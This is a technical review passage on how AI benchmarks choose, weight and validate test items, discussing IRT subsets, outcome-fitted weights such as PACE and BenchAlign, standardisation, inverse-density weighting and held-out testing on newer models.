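Hofmann and colleagues found that multidimensional curves did worse than one-dimensional ones, which seems to contradict the WILD results. The likely reason is that they fitted each benchmark separately. Items within one benchmark tend to be alike, and 102 models may be too few to separate several abilities that hardly differ. WILD covers 163 tasks, so the extra dimensions have more variety to capture.

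Raw scores from an adaptive test are useless for comparing models. Each model receives items near its own level, so a weak model and a strong one will both get about half right if the test works properly. The comparison then depends entirely on the fitted item difficulties, and an error in those will not show up in the percentages.

### Small subsets, with and without annotation

Many evaluators prefer a fixed subset that every model can take. A common method represents each item by earlier models' answers to it, groups similar items into clusters and keeps one item from each. It weights each kept item by the size of its cluster, so an item representing 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items gets 30% of the weight. The method aims to reproduce the score on the full benchmark, so the weighted subset reflects that benchmark's mix of tasks, whether or not that mix is good.

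In *MetaEval* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues group items by how they separate models that know the answer from models that don't. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, 2.5% of the items were enough to estimate the full score with an average error of 1.2%. Their estimate combines the average on the kept items with the fitted model's predictions for the rest. The average gets the weight

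λ = β² / (β² + σ²/n)

where β is the estimated bias of the predictions, σ² is the variance of a single item's result and n is the number of kept items. If the bias is 2 percentage points and σ² is 0.25, the observed average gets 14% of the weight with 100 items and 80% with 2,500. The evaluator relies on the predictions when data are scarce and on the observed answers when they are plentiful.

All of these methods need earlier models' answers to every item, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses items by annotation instead. It uses GPT-4o to rate each item on 16 of the demand scales from ADeLe, the annotation method of Zhou and colleagues. The rest of the procedure is similar to the earlier methods. It clusters items with similar demands and makes a second estimate from curves fitted to each scale.

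They compared this with a method that uses IRT values from earlier models' answers. The test was to estimate scores on the 28,659 items of the Open LLM Leaderboard from subsets of 0.5% to 10%, usually for the 95 most recent of 395 models. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmarks | Items chosen from model responses | Items chosen from annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 2.30 | 2.41 |
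| Mathematics | 7.07 | 5.70 |
| Factual knowledge | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| Common sense | 5.34 | 4.90 |
| Science | 5.05 | 11.06 |
| Truthfulness | 6.66 | 8.67 |

Overall, the response-based method and annotation are about equally accurate. The results for single subjects are noisier, because the smaller benchmarks contributed as few as five items to a subset. Bean and colleagues also write that the error of the response-based method rose from 3.9 to 6.3 as the subsets grew, but this contradicts an average of 2.30 over the same sizes. By another count, annotation did better for 50 of 79 models, but none of these results is strong evidence that either method is more accurate.

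The main advantage of annotation is that it takes only 16 calls to a language model per item, compared with about 300 for a response-based method that needs the answers of 300 models. For a public leaderboard those answers already exist, so annotation saves no calls. It does save them for a new or private benchmark, where it may be the only option. Annotation did not transfer better across model families in tests by Bean and colleagues, who had suggested that choices based on one family might transfer poorly to others. With 2% subsets and items chosen using only Llama-based models, the response-based method had an error of 1.6 points on other models and the annotation method 1.9.

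### When the items agree on the wrong thing

A fitted slope measures how closely results on an item follow results on the rest of the table. Suppose models can solve 90 of the 100 items in a test of legal reasoning by recalling famous cases, and only 10 items require reasoning. Recall explains most of the results, so the fitted ability will mostly be recall. If reasoning is only loosely related to recall, the 10 reasoning items get shallow slopes and count for less than they would in a plain average. An evaluator who keeps only the items with steep slopes will drop the ones that test reasoning.

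Faulty items also get shallow slopes, which is why discarding items with shallow slopes often helps. In samples of 100 MMLU items, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items with random selection and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking. But the few items that test the right thing can have shallow slopes too, so someone has to read an item to tell whether its answer key is wrong. Near-copies get slopes that are too steep, because they agree with one another almost perfectly, and so they pull the scale towards whatever they share.

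The fit also depends on which models are in the table. If none of them solved an item, we know only that it is very hard, and Hofmann and colleagues note that all such items effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the fitted ones will quickly reach these items, and the method can no longer rank them by difficulty. Ho and colleagues similarly suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models had done well on them.

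Two abilities that rise together across all the models used for fitting look like one ability. If developers have so far improved mathematics and programming at the same pace, mathematics items will seem to be good measures of programming. A small subset of items can then fail on new models, for example by overestimating the programming ability of a later model trained heavily on mathematics alone. To detect this error, an evaluator needs an outcome from outside the table of scores, such as people's preferences or results at work, because more items of the same kind would not expose it.

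## Fitting weights to an outcome outside the test

Suppose a company wants to know which voice assistant its customers will like. It has many models' results on thousands of test items, and customer ratings for a few of those models. It can fit item weights so that the test scores agree with the ratings, then use those weights to score models that no customer has tried. Unlike an IRT slope, which measures how well an item agrees with the other items, these weights measure how well it agrees with something outside the test.

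The evaluator first chooses the outcome, such as customer satisfaction or success in an expensive trial, measures it for some models, and runs the same models on the test. A fitting procedure then adjusts the item weights until the weighted scores match the outcome, or at least put the models in the same order, while limiting how freely the weights can vary. Finally, the evaluator applies the weights to models left out of the fit and compares the predictions with those models' real outcomes. When there are few models, the evaluator can leave out each one in turn and fit the weights on the rest.

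### Why a perfect fit may mean nothing

The last step is essential because a test usually has far more items than there are models with a known outcome. In this small example, 1 is a correct answer:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Model F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Model G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

Each model got two items right, so a plain average gives them all the same score. Weights of 30, 20 and 40 reproduce the ratings exactly. But if a clerk had accidentally swapped the ratings of E and F, weights of 30, 40 and 20 would have fitted the wrong ratings just as well. A new model that solves only item 3 would score 40 with the first set of weights and 20 with the second.

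When there are at least as many items as models, some set of weights can almost always reproduce any outcome exactly, even random numbers. With 20,000 items and 30 models, infinitely many sets can. Ranking the models in pairs does not solve the problem, because all 435 pairs come from the same 30 models.

Keeping only the items most correlated with the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models and nearly 60,000 candidate items. Even if every item were unrelated to the outcome, about 35 would have a correlation with it of at least 0.8, positive or negative, by chance.

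### Limiting the freedom of the weights

Song and colleagues wanted to predict models' scores on four expensive agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, from 100 cheap items in ordinary benchmarks. They compared three ways to limit the weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights on single items. Lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets most weights to zero. Their own method, PACE, first scores each item separately by how closely models' results on it follow their agent benchmark scores and how much it reflects the main patterns in the whole pool of items. It fits weights only after choosing the 100 items.

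These are the averages across the four benchmarks, with errors in percentage points:

| Method | Rank correlation, fitted models | Rank correlation, left-out models | Error, fitted models | Error, left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Ridge | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| PACE | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The method with the worst fit to the known models predicted new models best. This happened even though Song and colleagues chose the Lasso and Ridge penalties that gave the lowest error on the left-out models, which should have favored those two methods.

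A small error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, PACE's average error was the lowest of the four benchmarks, at 2.1 points, but its rank correlation was also the lowest, at 0.67. This is probably because the 14 models had similar scores, so small errors could change their order.

### Ratings from real users

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, fitted weights to the opinions of real users. They collected 776 ratings of seven audio models, each after a ten-minute conversation. Average scores on their full test of 15,964 items correlated with user satisfaction at 0.85. When they used fitted weights for 100 selected items, the correlation rose to 0.978.

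That last figure is too high to be a fair estimate for new models. Gan and colleagues left out one model at a time, but then calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used in the fit. They acknowledge that this inflates the result and give a fairer test in an appendix. There they fitted the weights on five models, predicted which of the other two users would prefer, and repeated this for all 21 pairs:

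| Items | Correct order, fitted weights | Correct order, no fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selected items | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| 100 random items | 75.7% | 83.0% |
| All 15,964 items | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Fitting improved the result by 5.5 percentage points, or about one pair in 21, for the selected items, but made it worse for random items.

Having many weights doesn't always ruin the predictions. Fitting all 15,964 weights still helped, although only five models were available for each fit. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also reports that linear fits with more weights than models made accurate predictions for left-out models.

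### BenchAlign

Gutierrez and colleagues had far more models to work with. Their method, BenchAlign, uses the Open LLM Leaderboard's results on 21,606 questions. They kept the 4,364 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models that had complete results.

BenchAlign learns from ranked pairs of models. A model's score *s* is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For every pair in which model *i* should rank above model *j*, the fit adds a penalty:

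penalty = log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the two are level and 2.13 if the preferred model trails by 2. The algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. Every pair counts equally, so ranking the two best models in the wrong order adds the same penalty as doing so for two mediocre ones with the same score gap. The method also allows negative weights, so a correct answer can lower a model's score.

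Having people rank thousands of models would have taken a very long time. Gan and colleagues needed about 111 ten-minute conversations for each model, which would come to about 18,500 hours for 1,000 models. Gutierrez and colleagues instead simulated the preferences with reward models, AI models trained to predict which answers a judge would prefer. The training set for helpfulness contains human ratings, but the one for honesty contains GPT-4's preferences, so the honesty rankings come from one AI model predicting another's preferences.

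The reward models scored the language models' answers to IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. IFEval is one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so Gutierrez and colleagues excluded its 541 questions from the fit and used the other 21,065. This avoids using the same questions for both the benchmark scores and the outcome, but the outcome is still a simulated judge's rating of answers to one benchmark, not satisfaction in real use.

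The hardest test was to fit the weights on smaller models and rank 142 models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The rank correlations with the judges' orderings were:

| Method | Helpfulness, ArmoRM judge | Helpfulness, GPT-2 judge | Honesty, ArmoRM judge | Honesty, DPA judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.199 | 0.188 |
| Best single task | 0.492 | 0.306 | 0.536 | 0.490 |
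| BenchAlign | 0.707 | 0.333 | 0.706 | 0.659 |

Two methods designed to shrink a benchmark while preserving its overall score stayed below 0.25 with every judge. This is unsurprising, because the overall score itself predicted the judges' preferences poorly.

Three of the four results are strong evidence that the questions contain information about the judges' preferences that a plain average misses. The evidence from the GPT-2 judge is much weaker. BenchAlign's correlation of 0.333 has a margin of error of 0.139, and the method put 62.0% of pairs in the right order, compared with 62.1% for the best single task. Fitting 21,065 weights was therefore no better than choosing one task out of 52. Both helpfulness judges are supposed to measure the same quality, so the gap between their correlations, 0.707 and 0.333, shows how much the result depends on which judge supplies the outcome.

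The correlations also depend on which models are held out. When Gutierrez and colleagues held out a random 2% of models instead of the largest ones, the two helpfulness correlations rose to 0.895 and 0.800. A public leaderboard contains many variants of the same base models, so a random split probably puts variants of the same model in both the fitting set and the held-out set.

BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to reach its best results. When Gutierrez and colleagues added models from smallest to largest, the first 500 gave rankings no better than chance, probably because the smallest models could barely answer the questions. They also report that as few as 20 well-chosen models can be enough, but nobody yet knows how to identify those models in advance, so an evaluator with real ratings of 20 models can't yet count on matching BenchAlign's results.

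### When AI agents choose the weights

AI agents can now carry out the whole procedure, including writing the questions. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) gave nine AI agents three hours and $200 each to build a cheap test that reproduces the results of expensive benchmarks. Each test had to include at least 100 questions, with graders and weights, and give separate scores for coding, reasoning and professional tasks ("co-work").

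The agents could try their questions on four models and look up those models' available results on six established benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues then froze the tests, ran them on 13 models and compared the scores with 14 benchmarks. The agents had no access to the other nine models or the results from the other eight benchmarks.

One measure of success was pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that the new test and a benchmark put in the same order. The other was 100 times Lin's concordance coefficient, which also checks the level and spread of the scores:

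concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of test + variance of benchmark + (difference in means)²)

Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a benchmark and 60, 70 and 80 on an agent's test. The test ranks the models in the same order as the benchmark, so pairwise agreement is 100%. But each test score is 40 points too high, so the concordance, multiplied by 100, is only about 8.

The best design, by xAI's Grok 4.7, reached 74.9% pairwise agreement. No design could have exceeded 91.2%, because the benchmarks rank some models in different orders. A simple sample of 120 public tasks, with equal weights and a fixed number from each source, reached 68.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the best concordance on the benchmarks the agents could see, but Grok did better on the hidden ones. Each agent had only one attempt, so these results don't show which agent is generally the best evaluator.

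Grok's co-work test shows how fitting weights can go wrong. Grok tried the test's 20 questions on three of the visible models, which had similar scores on *GDPval*, the benchmark of professional work. It then searched for weights that would reproduce the models' order on GDPval and the small gaps between their scores. It gave most of the weight to questions that all three models passed and used the rest to create the gaps.

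Six of the 20 questions carried 93.9% of the weight, and the others averaged 0.4% each. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100%, but they scored between 71% and 82% on Fable 5.1's co-work test. When Zhang and colleagues weighted Grok's questions equally and kept the same answers, the co-work concordance score rose from 25.8 to 50.8, while pairwise agreement hardly changed, from 77.8% to 78.8%. Grok's questions were useful, but fitting their weights to three models roughly halved the test's concordance with the benchmarks' scores.

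### Choosing an outcome worth fitting

This method is attractive mainly because it ties a score to something people care about. Experts may disagree about whether a logic puzzle or a history question matters more to customers, but customer ratings can help settle the disagreement.

However, any flaw in the outcome carries over to the weights. If customers prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, the fit will give more weight to items on which confident models do well. This may be less of a problem when questions have correct answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, rankings from pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation above 0.9 with accuracy rankings, and writing style and judges' biases had only minor effects. There is no similar check for conversation or personal advice.

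Average preferences also hide differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan calculated separate model rankings for 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They argue that benchmarks should rank models by individual needs. A company with two very different groups of customers could fit separate weights for each group, but it would then have less data for each fit.

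Items can also get weight merely because results on them correlate with the outcome. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 items PACE selected to predict it were visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated the leading models well, while most of the models could already solve the simpler coding items. PACE also ignores the direction of the correlation when choosing items, so it can select questions that better coding agents fail more often.

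Such items may stop predicting well if a developer improves only a model's image understanding. Song and colleagues warn that developers could also train on the selected items if they are public. An indirect predictor may be good enough for a quick check during development. For a public claim about coding ability, the evaluator should be able to explain why each heavily weighted item is relevant to coding.

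With only a few rated models, fitting one weight for each of a handful of conditions is safer than fitting one for each of thousands of items. The evaluator can also penalize departures from equal weights, which keeps the score close to a plain average unless there is strong evidence for different weights. Requiring every weight to be zero or more prevents correct answers from lowering the score.

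Weighting can't make up for something the items don't measure. In the study by Gan and colleagues, 42.8% of dissatisfied users complained about robotic speech, and only 8.7% about poor speech recognition. Existing audio benchmarks don't systematically test how natural a conversation feels, so the fit could only give weight to other items that happened to correlate with it. For the score to reflect naturalness directly, an evaluator would need to add items that test it.

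## Finding how much influence each test really has

An evaluator who gives two tests half the weight each may expect both to affect the ranking equally. Suppose three models take a knowledge test and a coding test:

| | Knowledge test | Coding test | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 88 | 70 | 79 |
| Model J | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Model K | 92 | 30 | 61 |

The average ranks the models in the same order as the coding test and in the opposite order to the knowledge test. Model K leads model H by 4 points on knowledge but trails by 40 on coding, so the coding scores determine the ranking. Reversing the order would require giving the knowledge test about 91% of the weight.

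Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this mismatch in indices such as the Human Development Index and university league tables. One measure they discuss, from the psychological testing literature, is a test's effective weight:

effective weight = covariance(weight × test score, average) / variance(average)

Effective weights add up to 100%. In the example, coding has an effective weight of 111% and knowledge has −11%, because models with higher knowledge scores have lower averages.

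A negative share of variance makes little sense, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the variance of the average would shrink if one test's scores were fixed. If the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the test and the average. The squared correlation is never negative, but it doesn't show whether the test rises or falls with the average. In the example it is 100% for both tests, so evaluators who use it should also check the sign of the correlation.

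In the six indices examined, the stated weights hardly ever matched the measured influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the influence the developers intended, because the components were correlated with one another.

A mismatch between a test's weight and its influence isn't always a mistake. In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights sets how many points on one test make up for a point lost on the other. A buyer who values a point of knowledge and a point of coding equally should choose model H, even though the knowledge test has little influence on that choice because the three models score about the same on it. But it would be false for the evaluator to tell readers that knowledge determines half of the ranking.

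### What standardising fixes and what it distorts

Evaluators usually fix this by standardising the scores. For each test, they subtract the mean score from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation, so both tests have the same spread. In the example, model H gets −1.22 on knowledge and 1.22 on coding, model J gets 0 on both, and model K gets 1.22 and −1.22. The tests now have equal influence, so the opposite scores cancel out and all three models average 0.

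This also makes one point on the knowledge test count as much as ten on the coding test, whether or not anyone thinks it should. The differences in knowledge scores may even be noise. If the test has 100 items, chance alone shifts a score near 90% by about 3 points, which is more than the gap between neighbouring models.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) shows how unreliable a one-answer gap between high-scoring models can be. Lin and Lin split saved answers to mathematics competition problems into halves and picked pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on the first half and differed by one correct answer. In 8 of 32 comparisons, the model that led on the first half trailed on the second.

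Standardised scores also depend on which other models are in the table. Adding a fourth model that scores 50 on both tests would make the spread on the knowledge test much larger, so a point on that test would count for less. The three-way tie would become a clear win for model H, although none of the three models had changed. Model H's average would rise to 0.94 and model J's to 0.29, while model K's would fall to −0.36.

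Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardising may work badly when scores are very skewed, as they are here, and that it makes scores harder to compare over time if the means and variances change. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by always using the same mean and standard deviation, calculated from a fixed set of reference models.

The tutorial *Add or Multiply?* proposes multiplying scores instead of adding them, because rankings based on sums can change markedly with the choice of rescaling. When scores are multiplied, doubling every score on one test doesn't change the order. But multiplying doesn't give the tests equal influence. The products for models H, J and K are 6,160, 4,500 and 2,760, so the coding test still determines the ranking.

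### Counting the same evidence twice

Tests can have unequal influence even when their weights and spreads are equal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages standardised scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. The squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. Teaching has almost three times the influence because a lecturer who is good at it usually gets a good administration score too.

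Duplicates are the extreme case. If an evaluator lists the coding test twice and weights all entries equally, coding's share rises from a half to two-thirds. A model that is good at coding benefits, although the duplicate adds no new information about the model.

Duplicates can be hard to spot. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images and text, averages eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. According to Lin and Lin, MMStar took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista. They found the same question about a timetable, with the same four answer options, in the leaderboard's versions of both benchmarks, so that question counts twice.

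Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat tasks as voters. An election must count every voter equally, but a benchmark has no such duty to tasks, so similar tasks can share their weight. They propose several requirements for a fair method of sharing:

- Every task gets some weight.
- Nearly identical tasks get nearly equal weights.
- A small change to a task causes only a small change in the weights.
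- Adding a near-copy of a task hardly affects the weights of tasks that are very different from it.

Sorting tasks into groups and giving each group one share of the weight can violate the third requirement. If two tasks are barely similar enough to be grouped together, a slight edit to one could put them in separate groups and double their combined weight.

The evaluator also has to choose how to measure the similarity between two tasks, since Berriaud and Wattenhofer don't specify a measure. Two coding tests that cover similar topics may still differ considerably in the mistakes models make on them.

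### Weighting by inverse density

Lin and Lin measure similarity from short descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists gives the distance d between the benchmarks. Their similarity is

k = e^(−d² / 2h²)

Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The setting h determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The density around a benchmark is the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself, and the benchmark's weight is 1 divided by that density.

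Suppose the list contains a knowledge test with no close neighbours and two copies of a coding test:

| Test | Density | Weight before rescaling | Final share | Share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Coding | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 25% | 33% |
| Coding, copy | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 25% | 33% |

Coding gets half the total weight, however many copies of the test there are. If the two coding tests had a similarity of 0.5 instead of being identical, each would have a density of 1.5 and a weight of 2/3. Together they would get 57% of the total weight, because the extra test adds some new information.

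The setting h can matter a great deal. Lin and Lin set it to a quarter of the median distance, so only close neighbours share much weight. The 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis then count as about 12.5 separate ones. If h equalled the median distance, they would count as only 1.5.

To test the method, Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores from developers' announcements, covering 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. They used the weights to fit a single ability for each configuration, with a curve for each benchmark much like the ones behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then added four copies of one benchmark, refitted the abilities, and recorded how many places each configuration moved in the ranking. They repeated this for eight benchmarks.

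Configurations moved an average of 0.63 places under inverse-density weighting and 1.95 under equal weighting. Rewording the copies' descriptions raised the inverse-density figure to 0.96. Even with exact copies, one configuration moved 44 places under inverse-density weighting, so the protection is incomplete. The maximum under equal weighting was 73.

Inverse-density weighting did not improve predictions. Lin and Lin held out whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models using the rest, and compared this ranking with the held-out results. In one group of models, the average rank correlation was 0.839 with inverse-density weights and 0.840 with equal weights. In a larger group, it was 0.802 with inverse-density weights and 0.799 with equal weights. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selected set of ten improved the correlation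 by about 0.035 under either weighting. Inverse-density weights are therefore useful for stopping duplicates from moving the ranking, while more evidence is more useful for improving predictions.

If an evaluator already knows which entries are copies, splitting one weight among them works better than estimating similarity. Splitting the weight reduced the average movement to 0.15 places, and to zero when the fitting procedure also started from the split weights. Evaluators can also split weight among items, as the time-horizon measure does for families of similar tasks.

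Related tests that are not copies are harder to handle. RULER, a test of long-text processing, has six versions that differ in text length. Because their descriptions are similar, inverse-density weighting gives them the combined weight of 2.6 average benchmarks instead of 6. But one small model scored 91.2% on the shortest version and 61.4% on texts 16 times as long, so the versions do not all provide the same information. When Lin and Lin predicted the ranking on one length, adding the other lengths raised the correlation by 0.020 under equal weights and by only 0.005 under inverse-density weights.

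Similar descriptions are also weak evidence that two tests produce similar results. In scores from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between similarity of description and similarity of results after adjusting for general ability. Before cutting a test's weight because its description resembles another's, an evaluator should look for shared questions or compare the two tests' results.

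### When developers report different tests

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and only 10.3% of the cells in the table of 148 benchmarks and 354 configurations contain a score. Missing scores change each test's share of the total weight. Suppose one developer reports the knowledge test and both copies of the coding test, while another omits one copy. Under the inverse-density weights above, the knowledge test has a weight of 1 and each copy of the coding test has a weight of 1/2. Coding therefore makes up half the total weight for the first developer's model but only a third for the second's.

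No fixed set of positive weights can prevent this. Coding's share would have to be the same with the copy as without it, which is possible only if the copy's weight is zero. The problem is common. For a typical benchmark, only about 36% of the models with a reported score also had one on the benchmark with the most similar description.

Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the densities separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores for. If a model has no score on the copy, the coding test has no close neighbour and gets its full weight, which restores the even split. They tested this correction with copies that covered only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark:

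| Weighting | Average movement in places |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.68 |
| Inverse density, same weights for every model | 0.76 |
| Inverse density, calculated for each model | 0.15 |

Inverse-density weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting without the correction. With the correction, the average movement was smaller than under equal weighting in all 88 cases tested. Held-out prediction again hardly changed.

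The correction also helps when two organizations run the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis had its own results for 13 of the 148 benchmarks. When Lin and Lin added these as separate entries for models that already had a developer's score, the 13 benchmarks' share of the weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. With the per-model correction, it rose from 33.7% to 35.9% if both versions had the same description and to 39.4% if they had separate ones, so even a difference in wording can give a benchmark extra weight.

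Reweighting cannot replace a missing result. If a developer reports no coding test, the model's score will reflect only other abilities, and developers may leave out the tests on which their models do badly. Lin and Lin took a nearly complete table of BIG-bench results for 30 older models and hid scores to match the gaps they had found in developers' reports. The correlation with held-out results fell from 0.23 to 0.08 under both equal and inverse-density weighting. For an important comparison, running the missing tests will probably help much more than adjusting the weights.

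### Sub-areas hidden inside one average

The same problem can occur within a single benchmark. Suppose 80% of the questions in a biology test are about microbes, 10% are about animals and 10% are about plants. A model that gets 90%, 60% and 50% right in these areas scores 83% overall, but it would score 67% if each area counted equally.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to detect this. They group a benchmark's questions by how similar a model's predicted answers are, and calculate the model's accuracy in each group. Each group then gets a share

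p = w × e^(−((accuracy − mean) / b)²), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

where w is the group's proportion of the questions, the mean is the model's overall accuracy, and b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between groups. For k groups,

Harmony = −Σ p log p / log k

Harmony is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all of the total. The biology test above gets 0.07, because microbiology is by far the largest area and the only one with accuracy near the mean.

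Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. Part of this difference may come from removing more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony next to accuracy.

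Harmony is a poor measure of how large the gaps between sub-areas are, because b grows with the gaps. With three areas of equal size, a model that scores 70%, 72% and 74% has a Harmony of 0.98, and so does one that scores 50%, 70% and 90%. The results also depend on how the questions are grouped, and grouping by predicted answers requires access to the model's probabilities. Evaluators of closed models can group questions by topic instead.

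A low value is a reason to look at the sub-area scores, but the weights don't need to change if the benchmark's mix already matches the target distribution.

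## Checking that the weights hold for new models, tasks and uses

An evaluator chooses weights from past results and then applies them to cases that were not in those results. The models may be new, the tasks may be new, or people may use the system in ways the test did not cover. Weights can survive one of these changes and fail under another, so each change needs its own check:

| What changes | What to keep out of the fit |
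|---|---|
| Models | Whole model families, or every model released after some date |
| Tasks | Whole task families or whole benchmarks |
| Conditions of use | Results from real use |

Most evaluators hold out random items instead. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a held-out score estimates how a model would do on further items only if the held-out items are independent draws from a single distribution, there are enough of them, and they played no part in building the model. Even then, the estimate covers only items from that distribution. A new benchmark or a new group of users is a different distribution, so any claim about it needs further evidence.

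### Why random splits flatter a method

The items in a benchmark are rarely independent. Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that models' results on different prompts from the same benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the prompts have similar meanings.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items in 50 groups of ten, and each group is one word problem with different numbers. If an evaluator holds out 50 items at random, the chance that a given held-out item has no other item from its group in the fitting data is less than one in a billion. A method that only records how models did on each group will then predict the held-out items well, but it will have no basis for predicting results on a new kind of problem. Holding out five whole groups instead would expose this weakness.

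Models also fall into groups, because variants of one base model tend to make the same mistakes. This may be why BenchAlign ranked a random sample of held-out models more accurately than the largest ones.

Leaving out the right group does not give a fair test if the evaluator has already used that group to choose items. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) avoids this by choosing the tasks again for every split, using only the agents that were not left out.

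### Do selected demands carry over to new tasks?

The demand ratings in ADeLe illustrate both problems. To see whether they could predict a model's successes from fewer than the full 19 measures, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of one measure at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Six measures mattered most to the predictions: recognizing what one does not know, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information.

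With only these six measures, the average AUROC was 0.811 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.784 on new tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks. The full set scored 0.027 higher on both familiar and new tasks, but only 0.005 higher on new benchmarks. The other 13 measures therefore add little when ordering items from new benchmarks, the least familiar material.

The other 13 measures matter more for the probabilities than for the ordering. With only six measures, the expected calibration error rose from 0.012 on familiar tasks to 0.031 on new tasks and 0.056 on new benchmarks. With all 19, the error on new benchmarks was 0.038. An evaluator who needs success rates as well as an ordering has a good reason to keep the full set.

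The averages also combine models with very different results. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.814 for GPT-4o and from 0.781 to 0.666 for a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1. With a simpler predictor, logistic regression on all 19 measures, AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.710, the same drop of 0.091 as with the random forest.

The figure of 0.742 may be slightly too high. Zhou and colleagues trained the final forests without the held-out benchmarks, but they chose the six measures using a ranking from forests trained on items from every benchmark. The effect is probably small, because chance affects a choice of 6 measures from 19 much less than a choice of 100 items from 60,000. A clean test would rank the measures again for each split, using only the training benchmarks.

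Zhou and colleagues also added measures one at a time, starting with the most important. On unfamiliar data, the gains levelled off after about eight measures. They suggest overfitting may be the cause, in which case a larger training set could make further measures useful. The best measures may also differ between benchmarks.

The ranking also differed between model families. Logical reasoning came second for the Llama models, fifth for the OpenAI models, and outside the top ten for the models based on DeepSeek-R1. Recognizing what one does not know, unguessability, and learning and abstraction were in the top four for all three families. These rankings can understate a measure's importance, because shuffling it has little effect on the forest's predictions when another measure carries the same information. Logical reasoning could therefore matter for the DeepSeek-based models and still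 rank low if the forest can get the same information from the abstraction scale.

None of these tests covers new models. Each forest is trained on results from the same model it predicts, so a new model has to complete a good part of the evaluation before a forest can predict the rest of its results.

### When new models are better than the old ones

Small subsets of a benchmark face the opposite problem, because their users want to score new models on old items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. They first fitted the methods on a random 75% of the models and predicted the rest. Then they fitted them on the weakest half and predicted the top 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

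| Method | Random split | Stronger models held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, fitted regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, fitted regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustered items, weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Clustered items combined with IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, plain average with correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

An evaluator using the random split would have chosen the method that did best on it, but that method had almost three times the error of a plain average when the new models were stronger.

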